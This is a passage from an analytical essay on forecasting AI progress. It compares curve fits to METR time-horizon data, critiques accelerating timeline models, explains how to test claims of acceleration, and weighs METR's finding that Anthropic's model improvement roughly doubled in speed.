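Developers may also use a trend to slow themselves down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each company adopt limits based partly on its models' loss after initial training, and not cross a limit until it could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit, such as leaving out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. If companies adopt such limits, the trend will depend on their rules as well as on what is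 technically possible.

### Four curves through the same data

A random walk with drift assumes that the average pace stays the same, but AI forecasters disagree about whether it will. Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the growth of AI ability from the start of METR's version 1.1 data. On a logarithmic scale, the linear curve means steady doubling, the quadratic curve speeds up, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off.

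All four curves fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. Their scores on a standard measure of how well a curve predicts results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them.

| Curve | Average date of a 1-month horizon | Average date of a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years | Average doubling time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
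| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 | 2.4 months |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | | |

Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. But an error in current horizons would matter less than the choice of curve. If current horizons were ten times too long, steady doubling every 4.3 months would make up the difference in about 14 months, whereas switching from the linear curve to the quadratic one moves the 125-year date by 31 months.

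Leaving out individual results is also a weak test of a forecast, because it mostly shows how well a curve fills gaps within the record. A better test would hide the newest models and see which curve best predicted them. A METR researcher replied to Moss that the organisation's data go back to 2019, and guessed that steady doubling or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and still could not tell which curve fit best. The longer record has a kink in 2024, which a single smooth curve fits poorly.

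Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

### Why timeline models depend on the curve

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models when AI will be able to automate coding and then AI research. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI does both within a few years. One of the models behind the scenario gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

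That small change has a large effect. If the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach two thresholds.

| Distance to the threshold | Steady doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 doublings | 64 months | 33 months |
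| 26 doublings | 104 months | 37 months |

Sixteen doublings would turn a 5-hour horizon into more than 125 years of full-time work. The second row is for an AI whose horizon is a thousand times shorter. On the accelerating curve, that difference delays it by less than five months.

The pseudonymous critic titotal made this objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that the choice of curve largely determined the forecast. The arithmetic supports the criticism, because the forecast barely changes even when the model's main measurement is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

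There are still reasonable arguments for an accelerating curve. *AI 2027* predicted that longer tasks would require fewer and fewer new skills. Cotra, who works at METR, makes a similar point about large software projects, which people can usually divide into shorter pieces. An AI that could reliably do two-week tasks might then manage a project of any size by giving the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it worked even partly, horizons would lengthen faster than ability did. The argument justifies including an accelerating curve in a forecast, but the 10% figure remains a judgment.

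### How to test a claim of acceleration

People who claim that progress has sped up have to choose a starting date and a breakpoint, the date when the line bends. Either choice can create an apparent acceleration. Suppose an index of AI ability rises by 15 points a year, except for a jump of 7 points in the middle of the last year. A straight line fitted to that year has a slope of 15 + 1.5 × 7 = 25.5 points a year. Progress seems to have become 1.7 times as fast, although the rate was the same before and after the jump.

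Combining companies' revenues can have the same effect, as Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If one company earns $10 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 million and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

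To test a bend in a trend fairly, researchers should estimate how large a bend chance would produce if the trend had not changed. They can simulate many records with a constant drift and realistic shocks, search each for its best breakpoint, and count how often the bend is at least as large as the one in the real data. The simulations must include this search if someone chose the real breakpoint after seeing the data, just as the tests of extinction cycles had to include every cycle length. Researchers should also check whether a jump explains the data as well as a change in slope does.

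### A doubling at Anthropic

The most detailed claim of acceleration so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studied unpublished data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

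The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main results.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
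| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rough calculation shows how large random monthly shocks would have to be for chance to explain the main estimate. On METR's trend line, the index rose by about 29 points a year after the break, so the earlier rate was about 15. Suppose progress was a random walk with constant drift. If the monthly shocks were typically 1.6 points, slightly more than the average monthly gain before the break, a difference this large between the 19 months before the break and the 12 months after it would arise about 5% of the time. Smaller shocks would make chance a poor explanation, unless METR had searched many possible breakpoints.

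A single jump is a more serious rival explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-off step when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data count against that, because they kept improving quickly after the step. But a jump and a smaller acceleration can both be true. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Waiting ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the ratio to 1.69.

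A newer model offers a partial check. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Kaplan's December article mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. A commenter judged this to be on trend. A gain of 6.9 points takes about three months at the new pace and five and a half months at the old one, so whether the commenter is right depends on when Anthropic finished each model.

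Anyone outside Anthropic has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR describes the removed material cautiously, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's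 Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. That leaves several other causes, including new training methods and hiring.

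In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer argues that Anthropic may simply have repeated OpenAI's earlier speedup. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and nobody attributed that speedup to AI assistants. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025. On this view, the leading edge of the industry has sped up once, though the company in front has changed. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer.

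If a new training method caused the break, progress should continue at the new, faster pace, whereas if help from AI caused it, the pace should keep increasing as the models improve. One year of data after the break is too little to tell which is happening.

AI would have to help researchers a great deal to double the overall pace of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* explains why faster coding produces a smaller gain in overall progress. Coding is only part of researchers' work, their experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress. If the share is 70% and nothing else speeds up, algorithms must improve (2 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 2.4, times as fast to double the overall pace.

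Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12. But in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

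OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as much AI output in November 2026 as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher barely rose, according to published company data cited in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026). Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion. The data do suggest that writing code was not the main limit on experiments, although AI could still help researchers choose better ones.

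Cotra points out that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings strongly suggest that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected. The findings are only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it later. A doubling so far shows that this shortage has not been decisive yet.

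### Forecasts that have come due

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model then had a horizon of about 5 hours. By the end of December, doubling every 7 months would give about 17 hours, and doubling every 4 months would give about 46 hours. Cotra chose a median above 17 hours because the trend might have sped up.

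Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Her January forecast now looks better than she thought in March. By November, the best models could reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That is well above her median of 24 hours, but it is at the top of her original range, where results should fall fairly often. Her revised guess would require horizons to grow another 2.5-fold in a few weeks. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks during the year and had trouble measuring the longest horizons. Still, she may have revised her forecast too much in response to one model.

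Other forecasters also expected too little. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. METR's November estimate was still tenfold a year, though the prediction also covers 2027.

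Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry by September, though Amodei later said it was true inside Anthropic. He had not made clear whose code counted, so the prediction was hard to score.

Forecasts of solar power have been far off in both directions. Farmer and Lafond mention a simple extrapolation in which solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, and contrast it with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity by 2050. According to the think tank Ember, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity is only a fraction of all energy, so the extrapolation will prove far too high.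 But solar's output had doubled in three years, and at a similar pace it will pass the agency's figure decades early.
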